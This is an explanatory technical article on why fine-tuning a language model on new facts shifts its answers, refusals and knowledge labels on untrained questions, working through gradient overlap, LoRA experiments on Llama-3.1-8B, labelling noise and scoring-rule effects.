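# Why a language model's factual answers change after further training

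## How a model stores facts and how one training step changes other answers

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, and during this pre-training it learns many facts about the world that it can later recall when asked. Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on a smaller set of examples. People use it, among other things, to add facts that are too recent or too obscure to be in the original training data. The model usually retains the added facts, but they are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so its answers to questions it wasn't fine-tuned on change too.

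In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 21,036 questions they had built from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. They picked ten questions at random from those the model never got right, trained it on the correct answers, and retested it on the whole set. It had learned all ten. Before training, it had declined 3,189 questions, about 15 percent, with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information"; afterwards it declined none. The number of different answers it gave to the same questions fell from 48,136 to 22,804. The ten examples fit into one batch of sixteen, and the researchers went through the data ten times, so these changes came from about ten updates to the weights. With so few updates, a good part of the explanation has to lie in what a single update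 does.

### From a question to a probability

A fact, in this literature, is a subject, a relation and an object: Paris, *capital of*, France. Researchers test it as a question with a short answer, and a model has the fact if it produces the answer. (Whether it does can depend on the prompt, so they usually ask several times and label the fact by how often the answer comes out right.)

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, put the usual vocabulary at 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Given a question, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token:

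p(y) = exp(z(y)) / (sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j)

Here z(y) is the logit of token y. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit changes none of them. Adding 0.7 to a single logit roughly doubles that token's odds. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. This also applies to a refusal such as "I don't know". The output has no separate mechanism for declining, so the probabilities of the refusal and all other answers, such as London and Paris, must sum to 1.

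Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers. The cross-entropy loss for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer, so the loss is 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Gradient descent changes every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate scales the size of the change. The loss includes only the target answers, so nothing in the procedure keeps the model's answers to other questions from changing.

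Updating all the weights of a large model is expensive, and Pletenev and colleagues used a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves an original weight matrix W0 as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. In this experiment it was 1, and the researchers attached the additions only to the feed-forward layers. A feed-forward matrix in Llama-3.1-8B measures 4,096 by 14,336, so it has about 59 million entries, while its rank-one addition has 18,432. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) points out that the few new parameters act through a frozen network, which limits what an update can change. With rank 1, BA turns any input into a multiple of one fixed direction, and the input determines only the multiple's size and sign.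 The addition therefore shifts the matrix's output along the same line for every question, so even a small adapter can affect answers other than the ones it was trained to change.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token of the input, and each layer adds to that vector. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately.

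The correct continuation of the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", an example from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), is "Apple". Recall starts with the name, and neither "Beats" nor "Music" identifies the company by itself. According to the summary of earlier work in *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), early attention gathers the tokens of a name into the vector at its last token. In this example, the vector at "Music" then represents the company.

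What the model has stored about the company then comes in mainly through the feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that one can read such a layer as a memory with keys and values. The layer compares the incoming vector x with each row k(i) of a first matrix, the keys, and uses the results as weights in a sum over the rows v(i) of a second matrix, the values:

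FF(x) = sum over i of f(x · k(i)) v(i)

The function f typically sets negative results to zero. A key that resembles the input gets a large weight, and its value goes into the output. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had people inspect the 25 pieces of text that triggered each key most strongly. The annotators found at least one pattern for every key. For example, one key in the lowest layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the highest responded to text about television shows. A layer combines many values rather than retrieving each fact from a single one. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value in it.

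By the middle and upper layers, the vector at the last subject token encodes many associations with the subject. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this vector in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. They listed the 50 tokens to which it pointed most strongly, and close to half were words that Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject. For Iron Man, these words included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers at that position in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30 percent.

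The model works from left to right, so the vector at "Music" cannot contain anything about the words "is owned by", which come later. Attention first brings information about the relation to the last token of the prompt. In later layers, it retrieves the attribute that the relation calls for from the subject's vector. When the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the subject in those layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 percent. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, respond to the relation and promote answers typical of it regardless of the subject. This helps explain why wrong answers of the right kind often rank near the top.

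*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) also points to the feed-forward layers, using a different method. The researchers gave the largest GPT-2 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject so that the model lost the answer (Seattle). They then restored the clean vector at one token and one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last subject token, recovered 8.7 points. When they restored only one component at that token, the feed-forward part recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes feed-forward modules built to hold a chosen set of facts. The researchers froze such a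 module inside a one-layer transformer, trained the rest, and then swapped in a module with other facts. With some simplifications, the transformer could recall the new facts.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. They found the feed-forward pattern in the GPT and Llama families (the model in the opening case is a Llama), but in Qwen models the earliest attention layers contributed more. Tracing also doesn't show an engineer which layer to edit. According to figures cited in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the strength of the tracing effect explains a fraction of a percent of the variation in whether an edit succeeds, while the choice of layer alone explains 94 percent. The argument that follows doesn't depend much on exactly where a fact is stored, as long as the model recalls it by multiplying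 a vector for the question by a matrix that all questions share.

### The effect of one step on another question

Suppose the model consisted of its last operation only. Question a has a fixed vector k(a), its key, and each possible answer y has a vector of trainable weights w(y). The logit of y on a is their dot product:

z(y, a) = w(y) · k(a)

Now train on a different question b, with target answer t. The loss is −log p(t, b), where p(y, b) is the probability of y on b. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of y on b is p(y, b) − [y = t]; the bracket is 1 if y is the trained answer and 0 otherwise. Since the logit is linear in w(y), the derivative with respect to w(y) is that same number times k(b). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore adds to w(y) the vector

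η × ([y = t] − p(y, b)) × k(b)

Nothing about a has come in so far. But a uses the same w(y), so its logit moves by the dot product of this vector with k(a):

change in z(y, a) = η × (k(a) · k(b)) × ([y = t] − p(y, b))

The formula is exact for this stripped-down model. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives a general version for neural networks, and *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) applies it to language models. The last factor is the gap between the target and the model's current answer, and it depends only on b. Question a affects the result only through the dot product of the two keys, which measures their overlap. This number is the same for every answer, so it doesn't matter whether t is a sensible answer to a.

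In this example, question b asks which city a publisher has its offices in, and question a asks which city a painter was born in. For b, the model gives London a probability of 0.6, Paris 0.1 and "I don't know" 0.3, with "I don't know" treated as a single answer. Paris is both the correct answer and the training target. For a, the model gives London 0.5, Paris 0.2 and "I don't know" 0.3, and the correct answer is London. The learning rate is 1, each key has length 1, and the overlap is 0.5.

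The first step moves the logits on a by 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.30 for London, 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.45 for Paris and 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15 for the refusal. To get the new probabilities, multiply each old one by the exponential of its change, which gives 0.370, 0.314 and 0.258, and divide by their sum, 0.942. The result is about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.27. On b itself the same formula holds with an overlap of 1, so the logits there move twice as far. That gives new probabilities on b, and with them the next step:

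| Steps | b: London | b: Paris | b: "I don't know" | a: London | a: Paris | a: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

After two steps, the top answer on b has changed from London to Paris, as intended. The top answer on a has also changed to Paris, although London was correct there. The steps moved the painter's scores only half as far as the publisher's, but London's lead over Paris was smaller for the painter to begin with.

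The probability of refusing on a has dropped from 0.30 to 0.20, though no training example said anything about when to refuse. This happens because the model gave some probability to refusing on b, and training on b pushes down every answer that competes with the target. With ten facts in the training set, refusal can be pushed down ten times, since it competes with the target of every fact, even if the targets differ. The pushes weaken as the probability of the target on b rises. If the model had already given Paris 0.95 on b, the first step would have raised the logit of Paris on a by only 0.025. By this formula, training on a fact the model already has changes its answers to related prompts much less than training on a new one.

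An overlap of 0.5, as between the publisher and the painter, is below the averages measured in two open models. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, compared the final vectors of different samples and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The study concerns reinforcement learning, but the update for a rewarded token has the same form. Tomihari also proves that if no overlap is negative, this part of the update raises the trained token more than any other in every context. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, offer a simple account of such overlap. They write each key as √α times a vector common to all facts plus √(1 − α) times a random vector of its own. In a space of many dimensions the random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α. On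 this account, the publisher and the painter overlap because both are the subject of a question in the same format, even if nothing else connects them.

Some methods write a fact into a matrix with less effect on its other outputs. Meng and colleagues treat a feed-forward matrix W as a linear memory and insert a new pair, key k* and value v*, by adding a rank-one matrix. The output for an old key k then changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k*) · k, where C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. This is again an overlap, but the factor C⁻¹ discounts directions that many keys share, a correction that plain gradient descent does not make.

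### What the formula leaves out

In the opening experiment, the readout was frozen and training changed feed-forward layers further down, the reverse of the case just worked through. For a weight matrix inside the network, Palit and colleagues show that a gradient step on new fact b shifts the hidden vector of old fact a by the overlap of their keys times the error signal from b. This error signal is a direction in the hidden space, rather than a list with one entry per answer as it was for the readout. In the usual LoRA set-up, B starts at zero and A at random values, so the first step changes only B, and the relevant overlap is between A k(a) and A k(b). At rank 1, both are single numbers, and their product can be negative.

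A real model also has dozens of layers, and an update to any of them changes the keys that later layers receive. Ren's general formula replaces the single overlap with a matrix. Tomihari splits this matrix into two parts. The first is the overlap of the final vectors, as above, and the second comes from changes in the vectors themselves. With fixed keys, training on Paris never raises the logit of Lyon. But when the keys move towards the weight vector of Paris, the second part can also raise the logits of answers with similar weight vectors.

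Normalization is also missing. Transformers rescale their vectors to a standard length at several points, so a large push shared by all questions shrinks the differences between them. This affects whether an old fact is gone or only hidden. The general formula is an approximation for small steps, because Ren drops terms that grow with the square of the learning rate and acknowledges that they can matter over a long training run. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while most fine-tuning uses optimisers such as Adam that rescale the step for each weight separately. The signs and rough order of the effects should carry over to a real model more reliably than numbers like those in the table.

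## Counting and classifying changed answers

The formula for a single step gives the direction in which the scores on other questions move, but not how many answers change in a real model. Those changes are hard to count because a model may answer a question correctly after one set of worked examples and wrongly after another. One attempt before training and one afterwards can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the training. Researchers instead label each fact based on repeated attempts, before and after training, and count the labels that change.

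### Labels for what a model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced the labels in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Their method, SliCK (sampling-based categorization of knowledge), uses few-shot prompts, which put a few solved examples before the question. A prompt asking for Ron Konopka's occupation, for instance, first gave the occupations of four other people. They drew ten different sets of four examples for each relation, such as occupation. With each set, the model (Google's PaLM 2-S) gave one greedy answer, choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, choosing tokens partly at random. This produced 170 answers per question, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

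| Label | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some right | any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none right | at least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | none right | none right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

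In the training data, 24 percent of the questions were HighlyKnown, 23 percent MaybeKnown, 17 percent WeaklyKnown and 36 percent Unknown.

Nobody has an independent record of what a model knows, so researchers can only check the labels by how well they predict the model's later answers. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on HighlyKnown facts and tested it on facts outside the training set. It correctly answered 98.7 percent of the HighlyKnown facts, 60.1 percent of the MaybeKnown, 9.0 percent of the WeaklyKnown and 0.6 percent of the Unknown. Accuracy on Unknown test facts never rose above 3.2 percent, whichever category they trained on. When they used fewer than ten prompts to label the facts, the model later answered more of the supposedly Unknown ones correctly, which suggests that some labels had been wrong.

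Pletenev and colleagues used a simpler version with three labels. They asked each question with ten 4-shot prompts and called the fact HighlyKnown if all ten answers were right, MaybeKnown if some were, and Unknown if none were. Because they did not use sampled answers, they had no WeaklyKnown label, and such facts were counted as Unknown. Some of the "new" facts in their experiment may therefore have been in the model already. Their worked examples came from TriviaQA and did not involve the relation in the test question. They also scored more generously, accepting any response that contained the reference answer or one of its aliases.

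Other researchers classify facts differently. *When to Trust Context* (2025) still counts a fact as Highly-Known if 28 of 32 sampled answers are right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues ran each question 20 times and dropped the facts with the two middle labels from their main experiments. The shares of HighlyKnown facts in these papers are therefore not comparable.

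### From one new fact to 3,000

Pletenev and colleagues sorted the 21,036 facts in the DBpedia test set by how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered them correctly before fine-tuning. They labelled 2,732 facts HighlyKnown (always correct), such as where the Alfa Romeo MiTo is assembled; 3,931 MaybeKnown (sometimes correct), such as which network *Daredevil* is on; and 14,373 Unknown (never correct), such as who is in the band Ashes of Ares. They then trained the model on 1, 10, 50, 100, 500 or 3,000 Unknown facts. Some runs used only these facts, while others added either one or ten HighlyKnown facts for each Unknown fact, or one or ten paraphrases of its question written by a larger Llama model. After training, they repeated the labelling. A positive shift is a move to a better label, such as from Unknown to MaybeKnown, and a negative shift is a move to a worse one.

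The model learned nearly everything it was trained on. When trained on the new facts alone, it got at least 98 percent of them right at every size. The table shows the results of those runs on the whole test set and two outside benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions. TruthfulQA consists of questions that tempt people into a false answer, and the table uses the version with a single correct option. All figures are percentages.

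| New facts | Positive shifts | Negative shifts | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 67.7 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 68.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 24.5 | 61.5 | 30.5 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 66.0 | 30.6 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 17.2 | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 9.6 | 19.5 | 64.9 | 29.0 |
| 3,000 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 57.9 | 29.4 |

Training on ten facts did more damage than training on 50, 100 or 500. It was also the only run in which the number of different answers fell by more than half. MMLU scores show the same dip and partial recovery. MMLU doesn't depend on the knowledge labels, so the damage at ten facts can't be just a by-product of the labelling. TruthfulQA scores fell almost as far with ten facts as with 3,000 and didn't recover in between.

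Only 6,663 facts, or 32 percent of the test set, could get a worse label, because the rest were already Unknown, the lowest label. If the shift rates are shares of the whole test set, a negative shift of 24.5 percent means that more than three quarters of the facts the model had known at least some of the time got a worse label. For one trained fact, the same calculation gives about 17 percent.

The positive shifts need a correction in the other direction. The researchers left the trained questions in the test set to confirm that the model had learned them. At 3,000 facts, these questions account for about 14 of the 22.2 points, leaving about 8 for facts that the model wasn't trained on. Without the trained questions, the gap between negative and positive shifts widens as the number of new facts grows, from about 9 points at 50 facts to 11 at 100, 12 at 500 and 15 at 3,000. Pletenev and colleagues,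 who include those questions, observe that the gap shrinks.

Adding HighlyKnown facts had mixed results, although the paper calls it "a winning strategy". Adding one known fact per new fact raised positive shifts at every size of the new-fact set. It also lowered negative shifts at every size except one, where they barely changed. With ten new facts, for example, negative shifts fell from 24.5 to 18.1 percent. Adding ten known facts per new fact increased negative shifts at four of the six sizes. With a single new fact, they rose from 5.3 to 11.8 percent. With 3,000 new facts, they fell to 14.9 percent, but the model learned only 48 percent of the new facts. Paraphrases improved results on TruthfulQA, although no trained model matched the original model's 38.2 percent. On MMLU, ten paraphrases for each of 3,000 facts gave the worst result, 44.1 percent.

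To check their findings on a second model, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on one new fact plus paraphrases or known facts. Positive shifts ranged from 15.9 to 19.6 percent and negative shifts from 10.6 to 14.6 percent. They take this as support for their findings on Llama, and it does show that a single new fact can change many labels in another model. But positive shifts were more common than negative ones in Mistral, the reverse of Llama. With one new and one known fact, Mistral had 16.0 percent positive and 11.4 percent negative shifts, while Llama had 3.6 and 5.4 percent. For larger training sets, the researchers compared the two models only on TruthfulQA, where Mistral's score also dropped sharply between one fact and ten. The finding that negative shifts outnumber positive ones has therefore been shown only for Llama.

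### Four explanations for the largest moves

To find out why labels changed, Pletenev and colleagues looked at the two most extreme moves, from Unknown to HighlyKnown and from HighlyKnown to Unknown. They checked each one against four possible explanations:

- *Non-refusal*: the untrained model declined to answer, and the trained model gives the right answer. This can explain only moves up.
- *Explosion*: the trained model gives one of the over-produced answers, which it now gives far more often than the untrained model did. This can also make a fact look newly learned. The test set has one question about the borough that contains Aldersgate and another about the home city of General Motors Diesel. The correct answer to both is London, so a model that gives London very often will get both right.
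- *Target-based*: the trained model gives an answer that was a target in the fine-tuning data.
- *Domain shift*: the question's relation has the same domain or range as a relation in the fine-tuning data, meaning that it takes the same type of thing as its subject or object. The 390 relations in the test set fall into 92 domain categories, and the category for populated places alone contains 24 relations.

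The next table gives the percentage of moves that fit each explanation. For 500 facts, the researchers report only runs with added known facts.

| New facts | Move | Number | Non-refusal | Explosion | Target-based | Domain shift | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 4 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 1 | down | 5 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | up | 111 | 21 | 27 | 24 | 35 | 54 |
| 10 | down | 409 | – | 29 | 4 | 27 | 48 |
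| 100 | up | 185 | 20 | 8 | 36 | 69 | 77 |
| 100 | down | 314 | – | 5 | 11 | 51 | 54 |
| 500, plus 500 known | up | 748 | 12 | 7 | 79 | 84 | 95 |
| 500, plus 500 known | down | 802 | – | 1 | 23 | 81 | 85 |

The categories overlap, so their shares don't divide the moves among causes. A wrong "London" can be an over-produced answer, a trained answer and the answer to a question from a trained domain all at once. For the moves up at ten facts, the four shares add up to 107 percent, although only 54 percent of the moves fit any explanation.

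Trained answers and shared domains account for a larger share of the moves up than of the moves down, and Pletenev and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning from the same domain or target outweighs the harm. In absolute numbers, however, shared domains account for more moves down than moves up. At ten facts, 35 percent of 111 moves up is 39, while 27 percent of 409 moves down is 110. At 100 facts the figures are about 128 and 160, and at 500 about 628 and 650. The moves up may also include the trained questions themselves, since the researchers don't mention leaving them out of this analysis. If included, these questions could make up as many as 500 of the 748 moves up at 500 facts, and each would automatically count as both target-based and a domain shift.

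### How much coincidence would explain

An explanation that fits 81 percent of the changed answers is informative only if it fits a clearly smaller share of the unchanged ones. With 500 trained facts spread over 92 domain categories, nearly every question in the test set shares a category with some trained fact, whether or not the training affected its answer. Pletenev and colleagues don't report how often the explanation would fit by chance, but one can estimate it.

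If a category contains a share s of all questions, the probability that at least one of n randomly chosen training facts falls into it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With 92 categories of equal size, s is 1/92, and the probability is 10 percent for ten training facts, 66 percent for 100 and over 99 percent for 500. The observed shares for moves down are 27, 51 and 81 percent. At 100 and 500 facts, the domain explanation fits no more often than it would by chance.

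The 27 percent at ten facts looks better against a chance rate of 10 percent, but the real categories are far from equal. If the category for populated places holds questions in proportion to its 24 relations, it has about 6 percent of them, and ten random facts hit it 47 percent of the time. A match on either the domain or the range also counts, which raises the chance rate further. So even at ten facts the table can't show that a shared domain causes labels to move. (Experiments that vary the relation on purpose can, and they come later.)

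A wrong answer can also match a trained answer by chance. Five hundred target answers will include many common cities and countries, and a model that has lost a fact will often guess one of those anyway. The rate of such matches should be compared with the share of trained answers among all the model's wrong answers, or among the untrained model's wrong answers. The non-refusal category is more reliable because it is based on the model's own behaviour on the same question before and after training, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

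### Labels that move without training

The attribution table also covers only a small part of the changes. At ten facts, 24.5 percent of the test set, or about 5,150 items, moved down, but only 409 of them went from HighlyKnown to Unknown. At one fact, about 1,100 items moved down, and 5 of them went from HighlyKnown to Unknown. Nearly all the other moves begin or end at MaybeKnown, the least reliable label.

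Suppose the model answers a question correctly with 90 percent of all possible few-shot prompts. The probability that it answers correctly with all ten randomly drawn prompts is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Researchers would label the fact HighlyKnown about a third of the time and MaybeKnown the rest, depending on which prompts they draw. If they label the same model twice with fresh prompts, without training it in between, the two labels differ 45 percent of the time. The table gives the percentages for other facts, assuming that the prompts are independent.

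| Right answers per 100 prompts | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | Unknown | Two labellings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| 95 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 48 |
| 90 | 35 | 65 | 0 | 45 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 13 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 37 |

The last row matches a measured case. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded each question in 30 ways and put them to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Llama got some questions wrong at first but right under another wording, and for the typical question of this kind, it was right under only 13 percent of the wordings. At that rate, ten prompts would all get wrong answers a quarter of the time. The researchers also compared labels from about ten wordings with labels from all 30. Agreement was about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten attempts therefore give a usable label,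 but not a stable one. Kim and colleagues point out that the number of "never correct" facts is only an upper limit on how many the model lacks, because more attempts can lower that number but can't raise it.

Noise of this kind can't explain the difference between the 3.4 and 5.3 percent at one trained fact, because fresh prompts push labels up and down equally often. It could explain most of the 3.4 percent that is common to both directions. A fact that the model gets right 90 percent of the time, or 10 percent of the time, moves up in 23 percent of repeat labellings and down in another 23 percent. If 15 percent of the test set consisted of such facts, fresh prompts alone would move 3.4 percent of labels in each direction. That share is plausible, since 19 percent of the facts were MaybeKnown to begin with. Noise can't explain most of the 24.5 percent at ten facts, because there the negative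 shifts outnumber the positive ones by more than ten to one.

A move from always right to never right is very unlikely to happen by chance. If each prompt succeeds with probability q both before and after training, the probability of such a move is q¹⁰ × (1 − q)¹⁰, which is less than one in a million even at its maximum, q = 0.5. Chance would produce about 0.02 such moves in the whole test set, so even the five that Pletenev and colleagues counted after training on a single fact are too many to be due to chance.

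All this assumes that they drew new prompts for the second labelling, which they don't specify. If they kept the same ten prompts and used greedy answers, a model with no further training would get the same labels again, so every change would be an effect of training, though it could be a very small one. One wrong answer in ten turns a HighlyKnown fact into a MaybeKnown one, and that change counts the same in the shift rates as a complete loss.

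Labelling the untrained model a second time would have measured the noise directly, but the researchers report no such run. For multiple-choice tests there is a substitute. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the questions that flip from right to wrong and subtract the number that guessing would produce. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a before training and a′ afterwards, then (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its answers before training were lucky guesses, and the expected share of flips from luck alone is

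(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′)

If two models both guess at random on yes-or-no questions, the first is right and the second wrong on an average of 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of them. These questions seem forgotten although neither model knew the answers. The formula doesn't apply to open questions, which have no fixed number of options k. Wrong guesses on open questions also tend to be plausible answers of the right type, so it would be a poor assumption that guesses are spread evenly over all possible answers.

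For open questions, a control run can provide the baseline error rate. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on HighlyKnown facts and no new ones. It got about 4 percent of other HighlyKnown facts wrong. For models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the figure was 3 to 5 percent. Any loss attributed to new facts should be measured from that baseline rather than from zero.

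### When the scoring rule changes the count

Prompt noise affects each attempt separately, but a scoring error can affect all ten at once and move a fact from HighlyKnown to Unknown even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model always answers a question about a country with "Zurich, Switzerland", and a rule that looks for "Switzerland" anywhere in the response marks all ten attempts correct. If fine-tuning on short answers makes the model reply with just "Zurich", the same rule marks all ten wrong.

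Pletenev and colleagues used substring matching, which generally favours long responses because they contain more words that might match. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the example of "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which is marked correct when the right answer is Hopper. Unless the rule is limited to whole words, it can also match part of a word, as when "Romania" is marked correct because it contains "Oman". Fine-tuning on bare answers tends to shorten responses, which removes these accidental matches, so the model will seem to have lost some facts it never had. The worked examples in the prompts probably limited this effect by keeping many of the model's answers short before fine-tuning too, but Pletenev and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so the size of the effect is unknown.

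Work on other models shows that a scoring rule can affect trained and untrained versions of a model differently. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) rescored 35,821 questions after tightening its rule, which had also accepted responses that were only part of the reference answer. The untrained Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.48 points, while a version trained with the paper's method lost 0.31. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a large gap between strict and lenient scoring after LoRA training on data that repeated a single statement of each fact, and a smaller gap when the data contained varied examples. A shift of a point or two is small compared with the 24.5 percent at ten facts, but it's about as large as the differences at one fact.

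Sometimes the scorer makes a much larger difference. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) asked for a list of names separated by a vertical bar and scored only the first item. Llama-3.1-8B often wrote the name of the thing asked about first and the requested value after the bar. On one set of questions, it scored 14.0 under this rule and 27.5 when the whole answer was scored. The paper recommends comparing answer lengths across methods before comparing scores.

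Exact matching, which Gekhman and colleagues used, can reject correct answers. They read 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four differed from the reference only in how specific they were. Differences in specificity also affect the results under substring matching. Pletenev and colleagues list a positive shift for the question "Batata vada is located in which region?" The model answered India before training and Maharashtra, an Indian state, afterwards. It may have learned something about the dish, or only how specific an answer should be.

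Some changes don't affect the labels. A refusal and a wrong answer both count as failures, so a fact stays Unknown if the model stops refusing the question and answers it wrongly instead. Pletenev and colleagues do list one such case as a negative shift. When asked where John Bigger died, the model first said it couldn't verify the place and later said London. By their definitions, this is a negative shift only if the model had given the right place under some other prompt before the further training.

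Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by counting expressed uncertainty separately from confident error. In their results, the share of each depends very much on the instructions. Of the questions that a model first got wrong, it gave confident wrong answers every time to 36 percent. For another 2 percent, it never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", those shares became 4 and 32 percent.

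## Why refusals turn into answers

The knowledge labels don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, so they don't show one of the largest effects of fine-tuning, which is that the model refuses less often. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 3,189 of the 21,036 test questions. The table shows how many it still declined after training, for the runs where Pletenev and colleagues report a count.

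| New facts | No known facts added | One known fact per new fact | Ten known facts per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 758 | 816 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | – | 1 | 0 |

Training on a single new fact removed three quarters of the refusals, and training on known facts can remove them too. After training on one new and ten known facts, the model stopped refusing altogether. The known facts probably still caused large updates, even though a target that is already probable causes only a small update under the formula for a single step. The researchers had used worked examples to test whether the model knew these facts, but they trained it without any, on replies that consisted of the word "Answer" and the bare answer. A model that normally replies in full sentences probably gives such a reply a low probability even when it knows the fact.

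Training sets of one, two, ten and eleven examples left 758, 816, 0 and 0 refusals. The number of updates doesn't explain this difference, because each set fit into one batch of sixteen and each run made about ten updates. The runs differed in how many questions each batch contained. A model can fit a single example by tying one answer to one question. When ten questions have ten different answers, starting every reply with an answer helps with all of them, and that change is likely to carry over to the rest of the test set.

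### What the former refusals became

When a model refuses a question, the right answer can be its second most likely response. Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.5, the right answer 0.3, and all other answers a total of 0.2. If training on unrelated facts lowers the refusal's logit by 2, the refusal's probability falls to 0.12 and the right answer's rises to 0.53. The model now answers correctly, although it has learned nothing about the subject. On a question where a wrong answer was in second place, the same update makes the model start giving that wrong answer.

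Wrong guesses seem to have been far more common in Pletenev and colleagues' experiment. After the model was trained on ten facts, 111 questions moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown. It had previously declined about 23 of these (21 percent), which is less than one percent of the 3,189 questions it stopped declining. Other former refusals may have reached MaybeKnown, but if the shift rates are shares of the whole test set, only about 440 questions in total got a better label in that run. In that case, at least 86 percent of the former refusals didn't improve.

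After training on one new fact, the model stopped declining 2,431 questions, and one of them became HighlyKnown. Pletenev and colleagues write that positive shifts at this training size occur mainly because the model starts to answer questions it used to decline. For moves from Unknown to HighlyKnown, the evidence is four questions in each of two runs. The model had previously declined one of the four in the first run and three of the four in the run with an added known fact.

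### Training data without refusals

A simple explanation is that every target in a typical set of new facts is an answer, so training never rewards a refusal. If so, adding examples in which the target is a refusal should preserve the model's tendency to refuse.

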